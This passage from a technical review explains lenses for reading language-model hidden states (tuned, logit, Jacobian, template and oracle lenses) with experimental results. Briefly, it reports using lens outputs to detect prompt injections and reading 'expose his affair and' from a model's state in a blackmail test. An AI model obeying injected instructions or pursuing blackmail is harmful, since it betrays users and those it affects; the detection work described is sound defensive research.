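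They also used the tuned lens to estimate how hard a question is for Pythia 12B. Their measure, prediction depth, is the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing. They compared it with the training step at which the model's answer to the same question became fixed. With the tuned lens, the two had a positive rank correlation on all 11 tasks reported, and the correlation was higher than with the logit lens on 8 of them. On one set of question pairs, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. On another task, the logit lens gave the higher correlation, 0.347 compared with 0.156 for the tuned lens.

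Fitting a translator doesn't correct the lens scores in every model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) computes layer profiles from lens scores on several types of question. On the open model Qwen, the geography score at the last layer, 27, is 0.002 with the logit lens and 0.576 with the tuned lens. On Gemma, also an open model, tuning raises the geography score at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698, but the anomaly at the final layer remains.

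### Choosing the target

Depending on what we want to measure, a readout of this form could be trained to predict the model's output distribution, the token that actually came next in the text, or the final hidden state.

The model's output distribution is the natural prediction target for measuring how close a layer is to the model's output. It needs no labels, and it provides a target probability for every vocabulary token at each position instead of a single correct answer.

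Training a lens on the true next token measures the information the hidden state contains about the text, even if the model never learned to use it. Suppose that in some contexts the next word is "is" 90% of the time and "was" 10% of the time, but the model always gives each 50%. If the hidden state identifies these contexts, a lens trained on the true next token will learn to predict 90% and 10%. Its average loss will be 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for the model, so an intermediate layer will appear to predict better than the model. A lens trained on the model's output would learn 50% and 50%.

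A lens trained to match the model's outputs can still be scored against correct answers. Halawi and colleagues found that when a prompt contains wrongly answered examples, early layers often give more accurate answers than the last layer. They used the logit lens, which doesn't work well on BLOOM or GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in those models with the tuned lens. On a task about how two sentences relate, accuracy peaked at around 0.4 to 0.45 at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. Because the tuned lens learned only from the model's outputs, the higher early accuracy can't come from training on correct labels.

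The third option is to predict the final hidden state and then apply the unembedding. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) use linear maps to estimate the final hidden state from an earlier one. The maps predict the output more accurately than reading earlier hidden states directly in the final layer's space. They conclude that GPT-2 and BERT, another early language model, often reach the final prediction in early layers. This target suits a researcher who wants the whole vector, perhaps to see how much of it is already fixed. It suits output prediction less well, because training can reduce errors that don't affect the output. Suppose the final state has three coordinates and the unembedding ignores the third. An error of 1 in the third coordinate adds as much to a squared-error loss as an error of 1 in the first, although only the error in the first changes the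 prediction.

Because a tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it can show an answer at a layer that doesn't yet represent it. Suppose the prompt is "The currency of the country where Kyoto lies is", and a middle layer represents "Japan" but not yet "yen". "Japan" makes "yen" a good prediction, so the lens can learn to translate one into the other and show "yen" at that layer. Barez and colleagues make the general criticism that the tuned lens shows what the model is likely to predict and may hide the steps in between. They cite evidence that it skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. The Jacobian lens, which uses the model's average local sensitivity instead of a trained translator, is one attempt to avoid this problem.

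### Frequent words at early layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models, using passages from Wikipedia. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but only about a third of the final ones. About 80% of those early predictions changed by the last layer. When the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", that token first became the top prediction around layer 5. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

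Answers to factual questions showed a similar range. In three-token answers, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. "City" is easy to predict once "New" and "York" are in the text. Gupta and colleagues describe the process as "guess-then-refine" because early layers, which lack context, predict common words that later layers replace.

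The logit lens shows nearly the opposite at early layers, where most of its top tokens are outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing on those layers. They also checked whether the tuned lens artificially favors common words, and found that its average probability for each token was close to the model's own. When they trained a version that reduced the influence of "the" on the loss by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most common top prediction at early layers.

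That makes an artifact of training frequency less likely, but it doesn't show that the model represents a provisional prediction. Gupta and colleagues argue that choosing a frequent token is the model's best strategy when it has no information about the context. The same argument applies to the lens. If a translator can extract nothing from the hidden state, its best option is to set $A_l$ to zero and use $b_l$ to approximate the model's average output, in which common words rank highest. Common words at layer 1 could therefore reflect a provisional prediction, or just mean that an affine map can extract little from the hidden state.

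A practical response is to avoid relying on one lens. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) finds that predictions settle at later layers in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. It treats tuned-lens curves as estimates and checks them against the logit lens and against measures that don't use the final output.

### Low-rank lenses for larger models

A translator's matrix has $d^2$ entries for hidden states of $d$ numbers, so the cost grows quickly with model width. For several years, researchers applied trained lenses mostly to small and medium-sized models. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, introduce a cheaper version called OmniLens. It restricts the translator to the identity plus a low-rank correction:

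$$A_l = I + \frac{\alpha}{r} B_l C_l$$

Here $C_l$ reduces the hidden state from $d$ numbers to $r$, $B_l$ expands the result back to $d$, and $\alpha$ sets the scale of the correction. $B_l$ starts at zero, so this lens also begins as the logit lens. Including the constant $b_l$, a translator has $2dr + d$ parameters. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 64$, that is about 528,000, or 3% of the 16.8 million in a full translator.

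On GPT-2 Small, lenses of rank 64 had an average KL divergence of 0.60 nats from the model's output, compared with 0.54 for full lenses. The two kinds of lens agreed least at the first layer, where they had the same top token at 56.7% of positions, compared with 88.8% at the last layer. A study of early layers may need a higher rank.

Training a lens at low rank gives a different matrix from compressing the full lens. When Pettyjohn and colleagues cut the correction in a fully trained translator down to rank 64, its KL divergence at the last layer rose by 54%. Training at rank 64 instead brought the divergence within 7% of the full lens's. Very different matrices can thus produce nearly the same predictions, because they only need to agree on hidden states that occur and on differences that affect the output. This is a reason not to interpret the entries of $A_l$ as a description of what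 the later layers do.

Memory is the other obstacle. The KL loss needs a score for every vocabulary token at every position, separately for each lens. One way to save memory is to compute the loss on only the $k$ tokens that the model considers most probable, rescaling both distributions to sum to 1 over those tokens. But then a lens could put 90% of its probability on unlikely tokens without penalty, as long as it got the proportions among the top $k$ right. The alternative in OmniLens calculates the top tokens' terms exactly and estimates the rest from a sample:

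$$\hat{D} = \sum_{v \in H} p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v} + (1 - p_H)\,\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{p_{t_i}}{q_{t_i}}$$

$H$ is the set of top tokens, $p_H$ is their total probability under the model, and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are sampled from the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If the top tokens cover 98% of the probability and the logarithm averages 0.5 nats over the sample, the remaining tokens contribute 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 nats. The estimate equals the full KL divergence on average over samples.

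The choice matters most at early layers, as a comparison on GPT-2 Small shows:

| Training loss | Tokens in the loss, per position | Peak memory | KL, first four layers | KL, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KL | 50,257 | 16.3 GB | 1.02 nats | 0.043 nats |
| Top tokens only | 512 | 4.8 GB | 1.63 nats | 0.050 nats |
| Top tokens plus sample | 256 + 256 | 8.2 GB | 1.06 nats | 0.067 nats |

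With these savings, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They placed six in each layer, covering the attention and feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, plus one at the embedding and one at the final normalization. Together the lenses have 509 million parameters, whereas one full translator per layer would require 5.4 billion in total. Training took about 360 node-hours on machines with four A100 GPUs each. They also ran eight training steps on a model with 405 billion parameters, which was enough to show that the procedure runs at that size but not to produce a usable lens.

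Full translators could not be trained on the 70B model for comparison, so the evidence for the quality of its low-rank lenses is indirect. Some of that evidence comes from tests of detecting prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to make a model ignore its task. Belrose and colleagues had fed layer-by-layer predictions into a standard outlier detector, which flagged attacks almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. With the low-rank lenses, the detector does equally well at every model size, and on those five tasks it ranks an attacked prompt as more anomalous than a normal one 99.7% of the time on average. Attacks are harder to detect on ARC-Easy, a set of relatively easy science questions, where the 70B lenses score 80% and the logit lens 68%.

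### Lenses on image tokens

A lens trained to match the model's output can work poorly where that output means little. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied language models that take images as input. A separate network turns each image patch into a vector, and a small trained connector maps that vector into the language model's embedding space. The mapped vector then passes through the layers like a token embedding, although it doesn't correspond to a word.

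They trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million image positions from 2,000 pictures. An AI judge then looked at the five highest-scoring words for a patch and decided whether any of them related to the picture. The judge agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases. They compared both lenses with their own method, LatentLens, which searches a large store of hidden states from short image descriptions and returns the words whose states are most similar to the patch's. The table gives the share of image patches with an interpretable result, averaged over layers:

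| Language model | Image network | LatentLens | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | DINOv2 | 77.4% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | SigLIP | 74.3% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| OLMo-7B | CLIP | 72.3% | 25.2% | 34.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B | SigLIP | 62.3% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

Tuning helped slightly on one pair and hurt on the other three. On OLMo with CLIP, it improved results at the early layers, but at layers 24 to 31 the share fell by 31 to 44 percentage points. This happened even though Krojer and colleagues started the translators at the identity and used weight decay to keep them close to it.

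The choice of target may explain part of this. These systems learn only from their captions, so nothing in training makes the output at an image position describe the patch. A translator that matches the output more closely can therefore produce words less related to the picture. Overfitting may also have contributed, because the training set had only 1.15 million positions for a matrix of about 16 million entries. The tuned lens may still have met its own objective, since the judge measured relevance to the picture, not KL divergence. But the results show that the hidden states contained far more describable content than either vocabulary lens revealed.

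### Do the layers refine a guess?

Belrose and colleagues interpret the smooth improvement of the tuned lens as evidence for iterative inference, the view that the residual stream holds a provisional prediction of the next token and each layer updates it. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) contrasts this with the circuit view, in which particular components perform specialized steps along separate paths, and notes that both can be true of the same model.

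One objection is that predictions should improve with depth in any trained network. An image classifier may detect lines in its first layers, then curves, then eyes and finally faces. It is easier to predict that a picture shows a person from faces than from lines, so a readout fitted to each layer would improve steadily, even if the early layers contained only features that help predict the answer and no provisional answer. The tuned lens has a separate translator for every layer, so it could show the same steady improvement in a language model that works this way. A stronger test would apply one lens to all layers. If it worked everywhere, the prediction would have to be present in a consistent form.

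Belrose and colleagues ran a version of this test on Pythia 12B. They applied one layer's translator to another layer and measured how much the cross-entropy rose. The increases were mostly small, but they tended to be larger when the layers were farther apart or their hidden states' patterns of variation differed more, so the format of the prediction, if there is one, changes gradually.

Their second piece of evidence uses the same readout at every layer. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss from feeding a hidden state $h$ straight into the model's final classifier, and let $F_k$ be the vector that layer $k$ adds. To a first approximation,

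$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \left\langle F_k, \nabla \mathcal{L}(h_{k-1}) \right\rangle$$

The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a layer lowers the loss when the vector it adds has a negative inner product with the gradient. If the gradient is $(2, 0)$ and the layer adds $(-0.1, 0.5)$, the inner product is $-0.2$ and the loss falls by about 0.2, even though the larger component of the added vector is orthogonal to the gradient.

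In Pythia 6.9B, the cosine similarity between the added vector and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, so at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. This alignment is still far stronger than chance, since only 5% of random vectors of this size have a similarity below −0.0006. Even early layers tend to move the state toward a better prediction in the final layer's format, which the objection gives no reason to expect. But nearly all of each update does something else, which could well include building ingredients for later layers.

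The third test removes layers. When Belrose and colleagues replaced a layer of Pythia 6.9B with one that adds nothing, perplexity barely changed unless the layer was the first. Earlier work on image networks had found that only those with residual connections tolerate such deletions. The Pythia result fits better with layers making small, repeated updates than with each layer building essential features from those of the layer before, because removing a layer should then disrupt the later ones. It could also mean that other layers duplicate what the removed layer does.

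Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, suggest that the first half of a model gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the prediction. They skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten grade-school math problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers but still affected the prediction at the current position. The logit lens also began to approach the final output at about the midpoint. That result alone would be weak evidence, since the lens often fails on early layers anyway, but the skipping experiments don't depend on it.

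Some architectures don't show smooth refinement. Huginn is a language model that passes its hidden state through the same block of layers many times. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) ran it on 100 arithmetic questions and tracked the rank of the model's final answer at each step. The rank jumped up and down with the position in the block, reaching its best values at the same layer on each pass. The hidden state may actually lose and regain the answer, or the other layers may store it in a form that the lens can't decode. The paper therefore recommends checking separately for each layer whether a lens works.

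## Reading tokens the model may produce later

The logit lens and the tuned lens both predict the next token, so they can miss information that a hidden state holds for later positions. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* explains that, given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up facts about the player at "Jordan", including "basketball" and "Chicago", before it reaches the words "the sport of". The next word is "plays", so an accurate next-token readout at "Jordan" should give "basketball" a low score. To find such content, a readout has to predict tokens further ahead.

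### Future Lens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a single hidden state is enough to predict the token after next in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New", "York" and "City", so the test is to predict "York" from the hidden state at "in" alone.

They fitted two kinds of linear readout at each layer, with a separate one for each distance $N$, where $N=0$ is the next token and $N=1$ the one after it. One kind maps the hidden state directly to vocabulary scores. The other estimates the final hidden state at the later position and decodes it with the model's own output step:

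$$\hat{h}_{L,t+N} = f(h_{l,t}), \qquad \hat{z} = W_U \, \text{norm}(\hat{h}_{L,t+N})$$

For "York", both kinds reached an accuracy of about 25% at layer 14.

Pal and colleagues also used the model itself as the decoder. They took the hidden state at "in", ran the model on an unrelated prompt, and overwrote the state at that prompt's last position in the same layer. The remaining layers then continued from the transplanted state. With ordinary prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", accuracy at layer 14 was only about 20%. They then replaced the words with a soft prompt, a series of ten vectors that don't correspond to words. They trained these vectors by gradient descent to make the output after the transplant match the original output, without changing the model's weights.

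The soft prompt recovered the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model. This accuracy rose with the model's confidence, from 26% in the least confident group to 95% in the most confident. It peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer.

Pal and colleagues measured the 48% only at positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average. The run with the soft prompt also receives "New" before it predicts "York", while the linear readouts receive only the hidden state. Runs with ordinary prompts also receive "New" and do much worse, so that token alone doesn't explain the result. But a soft prompt can learn a lot about text in general, so a stricter control would train one without transplanting a hidden state.

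Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried similar probes in their 2025 study of planning, but the results were inconclusive. They used a 0.3-billion-parameter model trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, and gave small nonlinear networks its hidden states from every layer and prompt position. For each distance ahead, one network predicted the future token and another predicted that token's final hidden state. The token predictions clearly beat chance only for the next token, and the errors on hidden states were about the same at every distance. They attribute these results partly to the size of the inputs and targets.

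The grammar may also give the model little reason to plan. Using their learned codes instead of probes, they found that the information a prompt shares with the model's later states fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On a task that required finding a path through a graph, this information stayed high for later steps and sometimes rose. The failed probes therefore don't contradict the GPT-J result, which came from ordinary text and a much larger model.

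### The Jacobian lens

A trained readout uses anything in the hidden state that helps it predict its target. The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic) instead measures how the model's present and future outputs would change if the hidden state changed slightly.

Suppose we add a tiny vector $\Delta$ to the hidden state at position $t$ in layer $l$. The change passes through the remaining layers at that position, and attention carries it to later positions. For a small enough $\Delta$, the effect on the final hidden state at any position $t' \ge t$ is linear:

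$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}} \, \Delta$$

The matrix of derivatives is called the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which number $i$ of the final state changes as number $j$ of the earlier state increases. If the entry is 0.5, raising the earlier number by 0.01 raises the final one by about 0.005.

The lens uses the average of these matrices:

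$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}} \right]$$

The average covers all positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. This gives one square matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers that follow:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

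If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this method is the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_l$ is a direction in layer $l$ that corresponds to one vocabulary token, and the token scores higher the further the hidden state extends along that direction.

Computing $J_l$ takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in the final state. With 4,096 numbers and 1,000 prompts, that is about 4.1 million passes, although many can run in parallel. Far fewer prompts may be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens averaged over 10 prompts beat the logit and tuned lenses on their tests. For most experiments, they took derivatives of the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

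### What averaging removes

The Jacobian for one prompt reflects both a hidden state's general tendency to make the model say a word and how the model uses that state in that particular prompt. Suppose a small step along some direction in one prompt raises the score of "basketball" by 0.3 and that of "Chicago" by 0.6. In another prompt, the same step raises "basketball" by 0.3 and lowers "Chicago" by 0.6. Averaged over the two prompts, the effects are 0.3 and 0, so the lens associates the direction only with "basketball".

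This procedure never compares the lens's prediction with the model's output, so the lens is not optimized to give the final answer early. The lens also ignores some correlations that a fitted readout would use. For example, let $a$ be a number in the hidden state and $c$ a number at another position. Each is either 1 or −1 and averages zero, and they agree 80% of the time. If the final score for "yen" equals $c$, the best linear prediction of that score from $a$ is $0.6a$, because $a$ and $c$ are correlated. But the derivative of the score with respect to $a$ is 0, because changing $a$ while holding $c$ fixed does not change the score.

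Similarly, the review argues that when a model represents "basketball", later layers usually compute associated concepts, which a regression on the final state also picks up. An infinitesimal change is too small to trigger much of this extra computation, so the derivative should stay closer to what the layer already contains.

That is a plausible reason for the difference, but it doesn't guarantee one. If later layers turn "Japan" into "yen" by a roughly linear step, the derivative includes that step too. The two methods would agree exactly if hidden states followed a normal distribution and each final state depended on only one of them. Under those conditions, Stein's lemma makes the average Jacobian equal to the matrix found by linear regression. Real hidden states meet neither condition, so experiments are needed to measure how much the methods differ.

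### Concepts in the middle, the next token at the end

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they tend to be words for concepts related to what the model is working on. In the last few layers, they show the next token instead.

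In one test, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top token was "orange" over a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar progression on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top rank around layer 71. The second, 42, reached it about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached it only in the final layers.

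Statistics over many texts fit the same pattern. The lens's top tokens almost never match the model's next token in the early layers, match it somewhat more often in the middle layers, and match it much more often in the last few. In the middle layers, the top token also tends to stay the same from one position to the next, as we would expect if it reflected the text's topic rather than a prediction of the next token.

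The noise at early layers could come from the model or from the lens, since an average Jacobian may be a poor approximation across so many layers. To look for a change without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the token embeddings of two countries and measured where the resulting hidden state lay between the two unblended ones. In early layers, its position followed the proportions of the blend. From around layer 38, it jumped to one country or the other. The model does change at that depth, but earlier layers could still hold concepts that the lens fails to decode.

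Even in the middle layers, the readout describes only a small part of the hidden state. About 25 token directions are typically active at once, and together they explain at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states beyond what random directions would.

### Do tuned lenses skip intermediate steps?

The three lenses give different tokens for the same layers when the model answers a question with "red" after working out that the planet is Mars. The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward.

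To test this more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted how often the concept was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of $k$ into one score. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop questions and word associations, and substantial for translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens scored lowest. It ranked almost none of the intermediate concepts among its top tokens for associations and rhymes, where the next token was only a period or a line break.

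The order reverses when the target is the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training objective. The Jacobian lens is worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens at most layers. The two tests measure different things, so neither result shows that one lens is more accurate in general.

A skipped intermediate concept can still appear further down the tuned lens's list, as "Mars" sometimes does, below words that fit the output better. The test sets come from the developers of the Jacobian lens, who chose tasks with hidden intermediate steps because they wanted to read those steps. On such tasks, the evidence for the claim is fairly strong. A researcher looking for unspoken steps would do better with the logit lens or the Jacobian lens than with the tuned lens.

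The comparison also helps explain the common words that Gupta and colleagues found at early layers with tuned lenses. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, removing the translator's constant $b_l$ makes the tuned lens's readouts nearly identical to the logit lens's. The tuned lens therefore predicts better at those layers because of $b_l$, which is the same for every hidden state. This suggests that, at least in this model, the common words come from the constant rather than from a provisional prediction.

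Much of the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from including later positions. According to the review, versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens on these tests. Gurnee and colleagues still found the restricted version more readable in some earlier layers. Their scores might not reflect this, because a concept counts as found if it appears at any layer, including the late ones where the logit lens works well.

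### Results on Gemma and Qwen

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) applies a published Jacobian lens to Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers. One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The token after "Dallas" is "is", so we would not expect a next-token readout at "Dallas" to show "Texas".

On the 25 questions about U.S. cities that the model answered correctly, the state entered the Jacobian lens's top five at the city's position at a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. For cities in other countries, the medians were 15 and 24, respectively. A wrong state tracked as a control for each U.S. question, such as California for Dallas, never entered either lens's top five at that position. Layer 7 is a fifth of the way through the model, so concepts can become readable earlier than in Sonnet 4.5, where they seem to become readable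 only a third of the way through.

At the last position of the prompt, the Jacobian lens showed the state before the capital in 92% of the U.S. questions. For the other countries, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of cases, which would make sense if the model had memorized those capitals as facts about the city.

They also looked for answers much further ahead. They asked the model to reason step by step and checked whether its final answer was already a lens's top token somewhere before the first word of reasoning. The table covers the questions that the model answered correctly:

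| Type of question | Questions | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 80 | 92% | 89% |
| Two linked facts | 44 | 43% | 39% |
| Deduction and tracking changes | 73 | 63% | 53% |
| Putting objects in order | 61 | 5% | 7% |

For the first three types, a plausible wrong answer reached the top in at most 5% of cases. For the ordering puzzles, wrong answers reached the top more often than right ones, so the model probably works these puzzles out only as it writes. The logit lens does nearly as well as the Jacobian lens here, so it too can detect tokens the model won't produce for some time. When both find the answer, the Jacobian lens typically finds it one or two layers earlier.

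A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B had mixed results. The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built the lens from 25 prompts and made new test sets. The findings on translation and misspelled words replicated. Scores for word associations looked poor, but the test accepted only one answer, and related words ranked well above others in the examples they inspected. The tests on rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental mistakes or because the model is weaker than Claude. The boundaries between groups of layers were also less clear. The reviewer considers the core claims replicated, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and therefore recommends it more for suggesting explanations of a model's behavior than for confirming them.

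### GPT-2 and the effect of common tokens

On 60 test prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Averaging over 150 text sequences instead of 30 made no real difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's ranks up to twentyfold in early layers, but the logit lens still ranked the token higher at every layer tested.

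The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on next tokens, as the results on Sonnet 4.5 would suggest, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on each of the five tokens after that, which is harder to dismiss. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, it trailed by 8 to 9 nats at every distance. In GPT-2 Medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest of these tokens to 7.3 for the farthest.

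One possible reply is that the lens averages over all later positions, so "basketball" can score high without being likely at any particular position among the next five. These tests also didn't cover unspoken intermediate concepts, where the lens did best on Claude. GPT-2 may be too small to compute many of them. Still, the results are good evidence against treating the Jacobian lens as a general forecast of upcoming text.

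Token frequency can also distort any comparison based on ranks. GPT-2's final normalization includes a learned shift, which adds a fixed amount to each token's score whatever the hidden state contains. In GPT-2 Small, this amount correlates with the logarithm of the token's frequency at 0.656. A lens can therefore rank the right token fairly high just because it is common.

Removing the fixed amount made both lenses score much worse. At layer 0, the median rank of the correct token worsened from 43 to 910 with the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still did better at all 11 layers, so frequency inflates the scores but doesn't explain the difference between the lenses.

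A modified Jacobian lens shows how misleading this can be. With all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_l$ set to zero, the lens appeared to do better at 7 of the 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all generic filler. Controls like the wrong states in the Gemma experiment protect against this, since a bias toward common words would help a wrong state as much as the right one.

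### Concepts without a token of their own

Each direction of the Jacobian lens belongs to one vocabulary token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write can appear only in pieces. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. The list of tokens also doesn't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to several.

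The tokenizer therefore partly determines what the lens can express. Qwen's vocabulary contains some whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, including ones that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". The reviewer reports that these tokens rank high at the end of ambiguous text, such as a crossword clue or a line that could be either prose or poetry, and suspects that other models represent similar concepts but have no single token for them.

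The Jacobian lens can rank a token low even at the token's own position. Zahedi and colleagues found that in Gemma, the lens ranks a country's name first or second at the name's own position from layer 1 on. At layer 4, it ranks the words in their antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at their own positions. Words with more dictionary senses tend to rank lower, such as "flat", which has 24 senses in the dictionary they used, compared with one for "decorative". They attribute this to the lens's averaging, which keeps a word's consistent effects but loses those that depend on its sense. The lens may therefore work better for names than for ordinary vocabulary.

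Gurnee and colleagues offer two extensions for longer expressions. The template lens covers about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens. For each word $w$, they have Claude write short passages that lead up to it without using it, and average the model's hidden states at the ends of the passages to get $\mu_w$. The direction for the word is then

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (\mu_w - \mu)$$

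where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway.

The template lens gave "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" where the Jacobian lens gave "black" and "phot". Its accuracy stayed about the same for concepts of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens's accuracy fell sharply. But the template lens sometimes jumped to the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. Both lenses learn from the model's upcoming output, which is consistent with the explanation that this kind of fitting causes the jumps. The template lens also needs a few hundred runs of the model for every word, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

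The oracle lens replaces the fixed list with short phrases proposed by a separately trained model. A second model turns each phrase into a template direction. The training rewards sets of phrases whose directions can be added up to approximate the hidden state. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variation on average, after rescaling to give every direction equal variance. Phrases can also express relations that a list of words can't, such as "expose his affair and", which was proposed for the hidden state at the end of an email in a test about blackmail. The method requires training both models before it can be used to read hidden states.

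## Predicting hidden states from token embeddings

The readouts so far predict tokens from a hidden state. Token-to-state prediction instead predicts a hidden state from tokens. The simplest version uses only the current token. For example, we could try to predict the layer 12 hidden state at a position knowing only that the token there is "France", and measure how close the prediction is.

### Splitting the variance by token

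To measure this, run the model on a large sample of text and record the token and the hidden state $h_l$ at every position. Average the hidden states of each token $v$ to get $\mu_v$, and average all of them to get $\bar{h}$. The squared distances from the overall average then split exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_i \|h_i - \bar{h}\|^2 = \underbrace{\sum_v n_v \|\mu_v - \bar{h}\|^2}_{\text{between tokens}} + \underbrace{\sum_v \sum_{i:\,x_i = v} \|h_i - \mu_v\|^2}_{\text{within tokens, across contexts}}$$

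Here $n_v$ is the number of times token $v$ occurs. If we predict $\mu_v$ at every occurrence of $v$, the within-token part is our squared error, so $R^2$ is the between-token part divided by the total.

Suppose "France" occurs twice, with hidden states $(4, 1)$ and $(4, -1)$, and "is" occurs twice, with $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$. The token averages are $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$, and the overall average is $(2, 0)$. The between-token sum of squares is $4 \times 4 = 16$, and the within-token sum of squares is $1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10$. The current token accounts for $16/26$, or 62%, of the variance.

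No other predictor that sees only the current token can do better on these data. Such a predictor has to give the same vector $g_v$ at every occurrence of $v$, and its error for that token is

$$\sum_{i:\,x_i = v} \|h_i - g_v\|^2 = \sum_{i:\,x_i = v} \|h_i - \mu_v\|^2 + n_v \|\mu_v - g_v\|^2$$

The cross term is zero because the deviations from an average sum to zero. Guessing $(3, 0)$ for "France" instead of $(4, 0)$ raises the error from 2 to 4.

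An affine map from the token embedding $e_v$ is one of these predictors. Its prediction, $A e_v + b$, is also a single vector per token, so it can at best equal $\mu_v$. It usually falls short because it has far fewer parameters than a table with one vector per token. For GPT-2 Small, the map has about 591,000 parameters, while a table covering all 50,257 tokens has 38.6 million. The difference between the two scores measures how much of the token's effect on the layer is not an affine function of its embedding. However, the map can use a rare token's similarity to common ones, while the table has no entry for a token missing from the sample.

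### How much noise the table can fit

With so many parameters, the table explains some variance even when there is nothing to explain. Take 50,000 token types, 1,000,000 samples, and hidden states that are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average for a token with $n_v$ samples adapts to those samples, so their squared distances from it sum to $(n_v - 1)\sigma^2$ in expectation instead of $n_v \sigma^2$. Summed over all tokens,

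$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 50{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.05$$

The result doesn't depend on how common each token is, as long as every type occurs at least once. A token that occurs exactly once gets a perfect prediction.

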